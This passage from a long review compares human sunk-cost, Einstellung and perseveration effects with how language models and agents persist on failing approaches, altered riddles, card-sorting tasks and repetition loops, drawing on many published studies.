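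Neither change produced a sunk cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, nor did giving it an agreeable or disagreeable personality. So prompting didn't make the model imitate the people who played airline presidents in Arkes and Blumer's 1985 study. It may still have learned a general rule that past spending shouldn't affect a decision, which would apply to invented projects as easily as to famous ones. If so, it applied the rule more reliably than the economics students Arkes and Blumer tested.

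Barkett and colleagues used Staw's task with its original dates, divisions and sums, so o4-mini could have recognised it. If it did, it may have taken special care to avoid the famous mistake, which would fit the lower sum it gave to its own losing choice. This is only a guess, but an invented version of the task would have tested it.

### Ten searches down the wrong path

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, used newer models and a task very different from the classic experiments. An agent answers a question by searching a small collection of made-up documents. One question asks which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. The correct path leads from the trials to a visiting delegation, then to its leader, Dagny Hollman, and finally to the laboratory Hollman founded. Another path leads from the organising committee to Meridian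 Analytics, a company unrelated to the answer.

Before the agent made its first move, Xiao and Yu put up to ten searches along the wrong path in its context, formatted as if the agent had made them. The agent could then make up to 12 calls of its own to search for and open documents. Xiao and Yu counted a change of strategy if at least one of the agent's own searches returned mostly documents from the right path.

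An agent might switch less after this history simply because its context is longer. To check, Xiao and Yu also gave agents a neutral history, with ten searches for unrelated documents in the same format and within 5% of the same length. Let *p₀* be the share of runs that switch with no history, *p_N* the share after the neutral history and *p_D* the share after ten dead-end searches. The total drop then splits into two parts:

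p₀ − p_D = (p₀ − p_N) + (p_N − p_D)

Part of the drop in switching comes from context load, the effect of carrying a long history of any kind, and the rest comes from the dead-end content. Qwen3-Next, a model from Alibaba, switched in 100% of runs with no history, 87% after a neutral history and 23.5% after the dead end. Context load therefore accounts for 13 points of its 76.5-point drop, and the dead-end content for 63.5.

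No other model came close to this. The other eight that took this part of the test always switched when they had no history or a neutral one. After the dead end, seven of them switched less often, by between 3.6 percentage points (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 17.4 (GLM-5), with Claude Opus 5 at 15. MiniMax M2.5 still switched every time. The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, did not take part because its safety layer blocked the fabricated histories. Dead-end work therefore made eight of the nine models less likely to switch, but seven of those eight still found the right path in more than 80% of runs.

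Xiao and Yu call this their sunk cost test, but several features make the label doubtful. If past investment makes an agent persist, more investment should make it persist more. Qwen3-Next dropped sharply after only two planted searches, and the other models showed small decreases or none as the history grew. In the published example, the last message before the agent starts work also tells it to continue from where it left off. After a dead-end history, that could be read as a request to stay on the wrong path. The neutral history contains no path to stay on, so some of the difference between the two may come from the agent following that instruction.

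It is also unclear to what extent the agents had detected that the path was failing. Nothing in the planted results stated this, so an agent had to infer it from the lack of an answer to the question. A person in Staw's task, by contrast, sees five years of falling profits. An agent that searches a little further along a path that might still lead somewhere may be overestimating *p*, without giving any weight to the searches already made.

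A more basic limit is that the agents had not made the planted searches themselves. A capable model might never make ten fruitless searches in a row, and if its context appears to show that it did, it may take this as a sign of what kind of searching the task calls for. Xiao and Yu therefore tried an exploratory version with nothing planted, in which they rigged the results of the agent's first five searches to favour the dead end. Many runs ended before the agent made a sixth search. Qwen3-Next made one in only 25 of 200 runs, but it then switched in 24 of those. Those 25 runs may be unusual, and this version had no neutral comparison, but the result gives little reason to assume that planted and self-made dead ends have the same effect.

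### Filling a net with crab

The fishing-net task measures over-persistence without mentioning investments. Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, designed it for people. Thirty players had 300 rounds to fill as many nets as they could, earning 25 pence for each. Every round offered them different amounts of crab, octopus and fish. A net could hold only one kind, so a player who switched kinds lost everything in it. The amounts drifted from round to round, and occasionally one jumped or collapsed.

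Suppose a net has room for 33 and holds 10 crab. Crab offers have fallen to 2 a round, and octopus offers stand at 8. If these offers stay the same, finishing with crab will take 12 rounds and starting again with octopus will take 5, so the player should throw the crab away. If the net holds 25 crab, finishing will take 4 rounds, so the player should stay with crab. The existing catch should affect the decision only by reducing the number of rounds left.

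Real offers keep changing, so Holton and colleagues wrote a program that simulates many possible futures and picks the kind that should fill the net soonest. In each round it calculates the value of abandoning the current catch, which is positive when switching is better. A player's *indifference point* is the value at which they are equally likely to stay or switch. It is 0 for a perfect player, positive for one who tends to stay even when switching is somewhat better, and negative for one who leaves too soon.

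People stayed too long, and they were more reluctant to leave when the net was fuller. A fuller net means both more work done and less left to do, so, as with the radar-evading plane, we can't tell from this result whether past investment or nearness to completion made them reluctant.

Holton and colleagues attribute the reluctance to attention. As a net filled, attractive offers of another kind lost influence on players' choices faster than a collapse in the kind they were collecting did. In a separate memory test, players located the picture of their current catch more accurately than the other two pictures, and players with a larger advantage tended to persist more (correlation 0.50). A few patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, persisted less than patients with damage elsewhere and filled their nets faster. People may therefore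 persist in this task partly because they stop attending to the alternatives.

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) turned the game into text and had five models play it 40 times each. Other researchers had trained one of the models, Centaur, on data from psychology experiments to predict what people do.

| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Best alternative chosen when switching |
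|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | could not be calculated | not reported | could not be calculated |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of its 40 games, and once in each of those, so it spent nearly all of its 300 rounds collecting whatever it had picked first. The order of the offers changed every round, so it wasn't taking the first one on the list each time. Newer models have since replaced all the models in the table, which describes the models of 2025 better than models in general.

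A model can get a score similar to people's and still play differently. Qwen3 32B persisted about as much as people did but filled fewer nets, partly because it chose worse when it switched. Centaur often named an option that was not available and had to try again, so its negative score may reflect erratic answers more than impatience. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to people on all three measures, but Molinaro and colleagues could not rule out that it had been trained on the human data, which were public.

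The text version may also have encouraged persistence. Its instructions stated the loss of the catch in capital letters, while Holton's players saw a bar on a screen and had about 20 minutes of practice. GPT-5 ran at its lowest reasoning setting, so this was a poor test of whether it could have worked out when to switch.

The main experiment by Molinaro and colleagues raises a further doubt about whether past investment played any part in the models' persistence in the fishing game. In this experiment, players chose a potion to brew and guessed its recipe. They built up nothing that they would lose by switching potions. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same potion as in the previous round 93% of the time, although only 7% of its recipes were right. People repeated their choice 54% of the time. The newer GPT-5.4, which played through a website as a person would, repeated its choice 84%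 of the time and tended to reuse recipes whether or not they had worked. If models repeat themselves this much when they have nothing to lose by switching, a full net isn't needed to explain why they do so in the fishing game.

### Why stories and step-by-step tasks disagree

Bose measured the effect of one sentence about past spending, whereas an indifference point reflects everything that keeps a player from switching. That could include bad arithmetic, a failure to look at other offers or a tendency to repeat the last answer. So a model could show no sunk cost effect in Bose's stories and still persist far too long with crab.

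Stories also make the task easier for the model. In Bose's stories, the model is told that the project has poor prospects and has only one decision to make. In the fishing game, it has to notice from the numbers alone that its current choice has become the worse one. The search task is similar, because an agent has to recognise a dead end before it can respond to one.

Training data may widen the gap. It contains many explanations of the sunk cost fallacy that resemble a question about whether to spend the last 10% of a budget, but don't resemble a choice between crab, octopus and fish. A long game also fills the context with the model's earlier choices. After 50 rounds of choosing crab, the model predicts the next word from a context that includes 50 records of that choice, which may be enough to make it more likely to choose crab again.

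People more often show the opposite pattern, with larger sunk cost effects in questionnaires than in real choices. It is unclear whether models reverse this, because none of these studies gave the same model both kinds of test. The results may disagree partly because o4-mini and gpt-oss-120B differ from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Does it matter whose work it was?

If agents persist to justify themselves, they should persist more with their own failing work than with somebody else's. Xiao and Yu tested this by placing a short summary of the dead-end searches before the question. One version described the searches as the agent's own work so far, and the other presented them as notes from a previous assistant.

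None of the ten models showed a statistically significant difference in how often it switched after its own notes and after somebody else's. The largest gap was in Qwen3-Next, which switched 8 points less often after somebody else's notes, the opposite of what self-justification predicts.

This null result is weaker than it looks, because several models had almost no room to show a difference. The published confidence intervals for Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol match what the calculation gives when every run switches in both versions. Opus 5 had switched in only 85% of runs when the dead end appeared as a series of tool calls instead of a written summary, so the summary seems to have removed the persistence that the comparison was meant to explain.

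The change was also only in the wording. Unlike Staw's students, the agents had not chosen the failing course of action over an alternative, and they had nobody to answer to. Telling people they made a choice they don't remember would probably be a weak test of self-justification too.

An older model did favour its own answers in a different task. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then asked again, usually with advice attributed to another model. Gemma changed its first answer 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when they replaced it with "xx". When they attributed the first answer to another model, showing or hiding it made almost no difference (33.2% and 31.3%).

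So a label can matter, at least for a small model that is unsure of its answer. But Gemma had invested nothing in its answers beyond giving them, and keeping one's own answer can be reasonable if it is some evidence of what one knows. Kumaran and colleagues also found that models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, which someone determined to defend a choice would not do.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tested something closer to the psychology behind Staw's explanation. People who write an essay against their own opinion often move towards what they wrote, especially if they feel that they chose to write it. Lehr and colleagues had GPT-4o write essays for or against Vladimir Putin, then told it to ignore the essay and rate him. Its ratings moved in the direction of the essay. In a second experiment with 900 runs, the ratings moved further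 when the researchers told GPT-4o that it was free to choose which essay to write, although they also told it which one would be more useful. The ratings after the two kinds of essay differed by 4.2 standard deviations when GPT-4o was offered a choice and by 3.2 when it was not.

As Lehr and colleagues point out, the basic shift doesn't require a human-like motive, because a model that continues a text full of praise is likely to produce more praise. They argue that this cannot explain why offering a choice made a difference. That may be right, but the two prompts also differed in their wording, and a model trained on human writing could have learned that people who volunteer to defend a view usually hold it. GPT-4o could then produce the pattern that psychologists attribute to self-justification without any need to justify itself.

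The missing ownership effect in the search task suggests that a record of dead-end work can keep some agents on a failing approach even when the work is somebody else's, so self-justification isn't needed to explain that persistence. Qwen3-Next is the best evidence for this, because it persisted often enough for an ownership effect to show. The result can't rule out that agents become attached to plans they have chosen themselves, because the agents in the experiment never got to choose one. To test that, researchers could let an agent pick one of two plans and work on it until the plan fails, then continue from the same transcript twice, presenting it once as the agent's own work and once as another agent's.

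## Does a familiar method block a better one, in people and in models?

People can stay with a poor approach even when they have invested nothing in it, because a familiar method comes to mind first and keeps them from finding a better one. Psychologists call this the *Einstellung effect*, after a German word for a mental set. D3, the programmer who spent half an hour on asynchronous calls, may have experienced this effect.

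### Water jars and smothered mate

In 1942 the American psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out water with three imaginary jars. They could fill and empty the jars as often as they liked, but only to the brim. If jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100, the answer is to fill B, pour off A once and pour off C twice: 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. Luchins gave people several problems that the same formula solves, and they soon worked through them quickly. Then he gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20, a problem worked through in Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*:

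practised formula: 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20

shorter solution: 23 − 3 = 20

Many people used the practised formula. That isn't much of a failure, since the formula gives the right answer and looking for a shortcut also takes time. Relying on the formula is more worrying when it can't solve the problem. In one example from *Mind the Trap*, a later study using the same task, the jars hold 14, 39 and 8 and the target is 6. The formula gives 39 − 14 − 8 − 8 = 9, but 14 − 8 works. Many of Luchins's participants said that a problem of this kind was impossible, while people who had not practised the formula solved it quickly. When Luchins told a class of schoolchildren that the test was timed and would affect their grades, only 3 of 98 solved the problem, compared with about 42% of children in calmer conditions.

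Chess players show the same effect with a method they have known for years. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet describe asking players for the shortest win in a position that could be won with "smothered mate", a famous five-move sequence, or with a less familiar three-move sequence. In a second version, they moved one piece so that smothered mate no longer worked. The table gives the share of players who found the three-move win, with strength in standard deviations above the average player. The weaker players saw only the second version.

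| Players | Smothered mate possible | Smothered mate removed |
|---|---|---|
| International Masters (+5) | 50% | 100% |
| Masters (+4) | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters (+3) | 0% | 100% |
| Class A (+2) | not tested | 63% |
| Class B (+1) | not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average) | not tested | 0% |

When a familiar solution was on the board, strong players performed like players about three standard deviations weaker, who would almost never beat them.

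The players said that they had seen smothered mate and were looking for something shorter. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, recorded the players' eye movements and found that they kept looking at the squares involved in smothered mate and spent little time on the squares they needed for the shorter win. Bilalić and colleagues concluded that the first idea directs attention towards whatever fits it, which then makes the idea look better than it is. The players were unaware of this. When the researchers told them about the shorter win, one insisted that it must have been a different position.

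Only five players took part with the familiar solution available, but other studies point the same way. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found the same pattern of eye movements in 17 experts and 17 novices. *Differences in the distribution of attention to trained procedure* returned to the water-jar task, testing 60 students in Japan. According to a summary in *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*, recent eye tracking on the jar task suggests that people who never find the alternative keep attending to the parts of the standard solution. This doesn't fully establish that their attention keeps them from finding the alternative, because people who haven't thought of it have no particular reason to look at its parts.

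### When the familiar method stops working

In most of these experiments the familiar method works, just not as well as another, but in a rathole the method is failing. Sheridan and Reingold also tested positions where the familiar chess move was a blunder. All the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and their attention gradually moved elsewhere. This is only partly reassuring, because a strong player can see at once that a move loses, whereas a programmer whose fix doesn't work can't easily tell whether the theory behind it is wrong or the code just has a typo.

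People do repeat failing moves when the feedback is less clear. *Insight into the ten-penny problem* cites an experiment with a geometric puzzle in which people who never solved it repeated their unsuccessful moves more often than people who did. The paper suggests that repeating an unsuccessful move can create a mental set, much as repeating a successful one does. That would be the closest laboratory equivalent of a rathole, although people may also repeat themselves because they have run out of ideas.

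Neurologists have a stricter term, *perseveration*, for repeating a response after the situation has changed and it no longer works. The usual test is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The person matches each new card to one of four cards that differ in the colour, shape and number of their symbols, and hears only "right" or "wrong". The hidden rule might be colour at first, but after a run of correct answers the examiner changes it to shape without saying so. A healthy adult makes a few mistakes and then tries something else. Someone who keeps sorting by colour is making perseverative errors.

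In 1963 the neuropsychologist Brenda Milner reported that patients who had lost tissue from the upper outer part of the frontal lobes in epilepsy surgery made many more of these errors than patients whose operations had spared that area. Some of them could say that a choice was wrong and still make it, which is rare in healthy adults. But in the fishing game of Holton and colleagues, patients with damage to a different frontal region gave up their catch more readily than other patients did, so frontal damage doesn't always make people persist. Card sorting is also not a reliable test for frontal damage. A 1991 study by Anderson and colleagues found that patients with frontal damage did no worse on average than patients with damage elsewhere.

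### Pilots who keep to the plan

Some of the best-documented cases outside the laboratory come from aviation. NASA researchers use the term *plan continuation error* when a crew sticks to its original plan after conditions have changed enough to call for a different one.

On the night of 1 June 1999, American Airlines Flight 1420 was approaching Little Rock, Arkansas, more than two hours late, as thunderstorms reached the airport. The controller warned the crew of shifting wind. They switched runways because of the wind and continued the approach, even though the crosswind exceeded the airline's limit. The aircraft landed in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and broke up. The captain and ten passengers died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, said the probable cause was the crew's failure to abandon the approach and to check that the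 spoilers, panels that help an aircraft brake, had extended after touchdown. It listed fatigue and the stress of trying to land as contributing factors.

The crew knew that they could divert or wait, so this was not the Einstellung effect. They seem to have misjudged *p*, the chance that continuing would succeed, and experience may have taught them to. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tracked flights near Dallas in the late 1990s and found that about two thirds of the aircraft that met a thunderstorm flew through it. Nearly all such flights land safely. Pilots were more likely to fly through a storm when they were close to the airport, running late or following another aircraft. The effect of being close to the airport resembles the completion effect in the sunk cost experiments. Following another aircraft is partly sensible, because a safe landing a few minutes earlier is evidence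 that continuing is safe, but that evidence goes out of date quickly in a fast-moving storm.

### Does a break help?

Taking a break is the standard advice for people who are stuck, and on average it helps a little. Sio and Ormerod pooled 117 studies in 2009 and found that people who set a problem aside for a while did about 0.3 standard deviations better than people who worked straight through. The benefit was larger for tasks that call for many ideas. For word puzzles, doing an undemanding task during the break helped more than resting.

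Breaks may help by giving people time to forget the wrong idea. Smith and Blankenship tested this in 1991 by showing people misleading words alongside word puzzles, and breaks helped those who had seen the misleading words. If breaks worked only by resting people, the misleading words shouldn't have mattered. Forgetting would help because an old idea can keep slowing people down even after it stops being possible. Chess experts who had just seen the position with smothered mate took 78 seconds to find the short win once smothered mate was gone, while comparable experts who came to that position fresh took 37.

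Most of this research uses puzzles that take a few minutes, so it provides little evidence about whether a programmer should go home after two hours on a bug. A break would also make the programmer forget details they were holding in mind.

### Familiar puzzles with a changed answer

Researchers usually test this in language models by taking a puzzle that is common online and changing it so that the famous answer is wrong. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) did this with 25 logic puzzles and 149 alterations. The eleven models it tested were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions, often giving the memorised solution with complete confidence. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) changed the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant does better to switch doors, so that the contestant should not switch. Several models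 still advised switching.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful comparison of models with people. It pairs each of 30 riddles with an altered version. One riddle asks how a cowboy can arrive in a town on Friday, spend three days there and still leave on Friday. The answer is that Friday is the horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, three days after he arrived, so there is no trick. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each of the 60 items ten times, and 100 adults answered six items each.

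The models got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered riddles right. All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell much less than the others'. In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick.

To test whether memory was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked for the rest word for word. The better a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Each one-unit increase on the memory measure multiplied the odds of success by 1.43 for the original and by 0.76 for the altered version. For a model with an even chance on both, a one-unit increase would change those chances to about 59% on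 the original and 43% on the altered version. This is good evidence that knowing the old answer interfered with solving the new riddle.

The comparison with people is less fair than it looks, because the models had read the famous riddles, while Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew them. The remaining participants had no remembered answer to interfere. A fairer human test would recruit people who know the horse riddle and count how many miss "Monday". Some surely would, particularly if they had to answer as briefly as the models did. The models also answered without extended reasoning first, and it isn't clear which way that biases the result.

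### Does thinking longer help?

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, found that extended reasoning could make things worse. They altered 84 competition mathematics problems and wrote 80 puzzles based on ten famous ones. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A model in reasoning mode rejected this as too trivial, treated the rabbits as temporarily infertile and calculated the Fibonacci sequence from the well-known rabbit-breeding problem.

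A model might fail such a puzzle because it missed the new condition or because it recognized the condition and then ignored it. To try to separate these causes, Jang and colleagues had another model judge from the opening of each answer whether the condition had been recognized, and scored only the answers where it had. On the puzzles, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B got 74% of those answers right without extended reasoning and 38% with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 80% to 66% with extended reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed (70% and 69%). So these models often recognized the condition and then reverted to the familiar problem as they reasoned.

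Answering the familiar version of an altered puzzle may sometimes be reasonable. Someone who sends a chatbot a famous puzzle with one odd word in it has quite possibly misremembered the puzzle, and a helpful reader might answer the question the person meant to ask. Jang and colleagues tested this explanation by adding notes to the altered mathematics problems, among them that the text contained no typing errors and that the model should follow it as written. Qwen3-32B's score on altered problems from the AIME, an American competition, rose from 33% to between 38% and 45%, depending on the note. Suspected typing errors may therefore explain some of the failures but not most of them. Cutting the reasoning off after 2,000 tokens raised the score further, to 54%, but lowered the score on the original problems from 75% to 31%.

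These models date from early 2025, and medical questions written to provoke the Einstellung effect suggest that reasoning has since become more helpful. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 such questions for *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning*. One describes a lethargic man on blood thinners, which would normally make a doctor worry about bleeding in the brain, but this patient has an invented syndrome and was born without a brain. GPT-4o recommended reversing the blood thinners because of the risk of a haemorrhage. The best models at the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1, scored 50% and 48%, while five physicians averaged 66%.

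Within a year models had caught up. Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, report 75% for Claude Opus 4.1, with the physicians still at 66%. With only five physicians, the difference is not statistically significant. The questions had also been public since early 2025, so some of the newer models may have seen them in training. The leading models did well on the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, but choosing questions the physicians had missed would make anyone look good next to them. The result therefore doesn't support Shidara and colleagues' suggestion that models may be less prone to the effect than people.

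Thinking longer probably helps in one test and hurts in the other because the quick answer is wrong in the medical questions but right in the rabbit puzzle. Further reasoning gives a model a chance to detect that a brain bleed is impossible when there is no brain, but in the rabbit puzzle it gives the model more opportunities to abandon the correct answer.

### When the changed detail is subtle

A missing brain is hard to overlook once a model is paying attention. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, used quieter changes. They built 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. Each pair has a control case and a near copy in which the deciding symptoms now point to a different disease. Their main measure asks how often a model that got the control case right gives the same diagnosis for the copy:

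trap rate = copies given the old diagnosis / control cases solved

The trap rate was 52% for GPT-5, 61% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In more than a third of GPT-5's errors, its answer ignored the deciding symptoms.

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models have stronger expectations and are therefore more likely to overlook contrary evidence. Their figures give this only weak support. A 32-billion-parameter medical model had the worst trap rate, 66%, but was less accurate than GPT-5 on the control cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than several weaker models. The cases were also very hard. Chen and colleagues chose ones in which two diseases were almost equally likely at the start, and GPT-5 solved only 54% of the controls. They compared models with one another and not with physicians, so the study doesn't show whether a doctor would fall into fewer of these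 traps.

To check that each altered case pointed to the new disease, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5 and two other models, and kept the case if at least two agreed. GPT-5 presumably approved many of the cases it later misdiagnosed. If so, it resembled the chess players, who could find the short win once the position no longer offered a more familiar one.

How often a model keeps an old answer also depends on the kind of problem, so a single rate of "rigidity" for a model would hide most of the variation. During conversations, *DERELAB* (2026) gave models new information that changed the right answer. On default reasoning, which uses rules that normally hold but allow exceptions, GPT-5.1 kept its first answer in 43% of these conversations. On problems about what members of a category inherit from it, it did so in 5%. The figure for the smaller GPT-5-mini was about 2%.

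### Card sorting for models

Altered riddles test habits that a model acquired in training, while card sorting tests whether it can drop a rule that worked a few minutes ago. Early models were bad at card sorting. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which GPT-3.5 Turbo was right only 25.1% of the time after the rule changed, about the same as guessing among four cards.

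Results from 2025 conflict. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found that every model it tested performed well below people, and that more turns under the new rule didn't reduce the models' perseverative errors as they do in people. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion about models that can read images. Scoring can affect these results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) counts a response as perseverative if it returns to any rule that feedback has ruled out since the last rule change. This definition is broader than the usual one and would also include errors from a model that simply loses track of what it has tried.

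Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, adapted card sorting to an office task. An agent handles scheduling requests with three groups of tools that do the same job. Only one group is reliable at any time. The reliable group can change after 15, 40 and 65 turns, and the agent finds out only when its calls start to fail. Ye ran each model 16 times, then 8 more times with an added instruction to reuse whichever tool had last worked and to switch groups after a failure. The table shows how often agents called no tool from the reliable group when that group had never been reliable before.

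| Agent's model | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61% | 52% |

Two of the models stopped missing the new group once the instruction specified what to do after a failure. Evidently they could switch but had not been treating failures as a reason to do so. The other two still missed the new group about half the time with the instruction. This looks like the behavior of Milner's patients, but it could equally be poor instruction-following.

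GPT-5.5 also shows that an agent can score low on Ye's main measure without being rigid. The measure takes the share of calls that go to the reliable group after each change and multiplies the shares together. An agent that always calls the reliable group and one other has a share of ½ each time, so after two changes it scores ½ × ½ = ¼. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.14 without the instruction, mostly because it kept calling several groups at once. This was wasteful, but it usually completed the task, and it is close to the opposite of perseveration. With the instruction, its score rose to 0.86.

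Warnings have a similarly mixed record in people. When Luchins told participants "Don't be blind", more than half found the shorter solutions from then on, and the rest carried on as before. A weaker version of this remedy for models that generate ideas is to ask for wild or absurd ideas outside the usual categories. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that this made a model's suggestions more novel, but they remained too similar to one another.

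### Attention in people, frequency in models

The usual explanation for people, given by Bilalić and colleagues, is that the first idea steers attention. For models, the usual explanation is frequency. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues argue that because models learn by predicting the next word of internet text, they do better when the task and the answer are common in that text, even if the task has only one right answer. Although the decoding steps were the same in both cases, GPT-4, now an old model, decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was likely and 13% when it was unlikely.

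Applied to the cowboy, the argument goes like this. Suppose that 99 of every 100 texts that begin like the riddle go on to say that Friday is a horse. A model that has learned this starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the horse, before it has used the one word that matters. By Bayes' rule,

final odds = starting odds × strength of the new evidence

so "Monday" has to count against the horse by a factor of more than 99 to change the answer. Real models don't carry out this sum explicitly, but it shows how a solution can be ahead before any work on the problem begins.

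Frequency explains why one idea comes to mind first, and attention explains why it stays there, so the two explanations compete less than they seem to. Chess players also think of smothered mate first because they have met it so often, and Luchins showed directly that practice causes the effect by comparing people who had practised the formula with people who hadn't. That is better evidence for frequency than any of the tests on models, because researchers have mostly had to measure how well a model already knew a puzzle and couldn't vary it. Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one model on the same riddle 1, 10 and 100 times, then giving each copy the altered version.

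Something like the attention account may hold for models too. Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph of a model's reasoning with the solution to the original problem and with the solution to the altered one. In wrong answers, the paragraphs drifted towards the original solution as the reasoning went on. Bilalić and colleagues describe a similar process in people, in which having an idea leads them to notice evidence that then confirms it. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the two processes analogous, because a model predicts each word from the words before it, much as one thought brings up the next. But unlike eye tracking, which shows where a player is looking, a drift in the written reasoning doesn't show which parts of the problem the model was using. The drift could also come from the influence of the model's own earlier words, which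 can produce repetition even without a familiar solution.

People and models differ most clearly in how the habit forms and what removes it. Luchins needed only a handful of practice problems to create a mental set in people. The nearest equivalent for a model is to put worked examples in its prompt. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) did this with GPT-4o and two Llama models, and the examples improved accuracy without changing the number of steps the models took. The paper still reports signs of a mental set, because the models needed several steps for problems that people solve in one, but a model that writes out its working will take several steps anyway.

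Clearing the context and starting again is a model's equivalent of taking a break. This should help an agent that has settled on the wrong tools during a session. It can't help with the riddles, because Fascendini and colleagues gave the models each riddle in a separate conversation, so the wrong answers about the horse already came from a fresh start.

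## Why does a model's output collapse into repeated text?

Clearing the context can't remove a habit that a model learned in training, but text loops depend much more on what the model has just written. When asked to list the 88 constellations, Google's small Gemma 4 E2B model gave mostly correct entries up to number 47, Virgo, then wrote Volans for every entry from 48 to 88. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports loops in seven of the eight lists that the model wrote without reasoning first.

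### From GPT-2 to reasoning models

Language models produced repeated text before they were used as chatbots. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had OpenAI's GPT-2 Large write 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens. Under greedy decoding, 73.66% of them ended in a phrase repeated at least three times, compared with 0.28% of passages written by people. Beam search, which compares several candidate continuations and keeps the most probable, also produced loops. In a news story about unicorns in the Andes, the model repeated the name "Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México" over and over.

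The most probable text under a language model tends to be repetitive. This is surprising because a better model should give good text a higher probability, and up to a point it does. But people keep choosing words that are hard to predict, perhaps because they avoid stating the obvious. Drawing tokens at random from the model's full distribution cut the repetition rate to 0.22%, but the results were often nonsense.

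Holtzman and colleagues proposed a compromise called nucleus sampling, or top-p. The software draws the next token from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, the set for *p* = 0.9 contains the first three. At *p* = 0.95, only 0.36% of GPT-2's passages ended in repetition, and the passages overall read much better than those drawn from the full distribution.

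Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) argued in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* that learning to predict the next word itself leads a model to give too much probability to repeats. Their method also trains the model to lower the probability of unwanted tokens, such as words already used in the passage. Human raters preferred its output to that of nucleus sampling, even though it was still produced by searching for the most probable text.

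Repetitive training data also contributes. Pipis and colleagues cite *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) as showing that models' repetition is correlated with repetition in their training text. They add that loops became less severe as models grew and the data for instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) improved. Severe looping then returned with reasoning models, whose training examples contain a lot of backtracking and rechecking.

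Repetition loops have persisted in structured output such as tables and JSON, a common data format. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, ran Llama 3.1 8B, an instruction-tuned model from 2024, with its recommended settings. It looped in 7% of responses to prose-writing prompts and 16% of responses to prompts for structured output. For the newer Qwen3-4B, the figures were 0% and 21%.

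### How each copy makes the next more likely

Once a phrase has appeared a few times, the model gives it a higher probability of appearing again. Holtzman and colleagues found this for the vast majority of phrases they tested, including random strings of words, so the phrase doesn't have to be likely to begin with.

Part of the explanation lies in attention heads, components that give each earlier token in the context a weight and pass on information from the tokens with the most weight. Some of them are *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. In the unicorn story, this would work as follows:

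1. The model has just produced "Universidad", which already appears earlier in the context.
2. An induction head puts its weight on the word that followed it last time, "Nacional".
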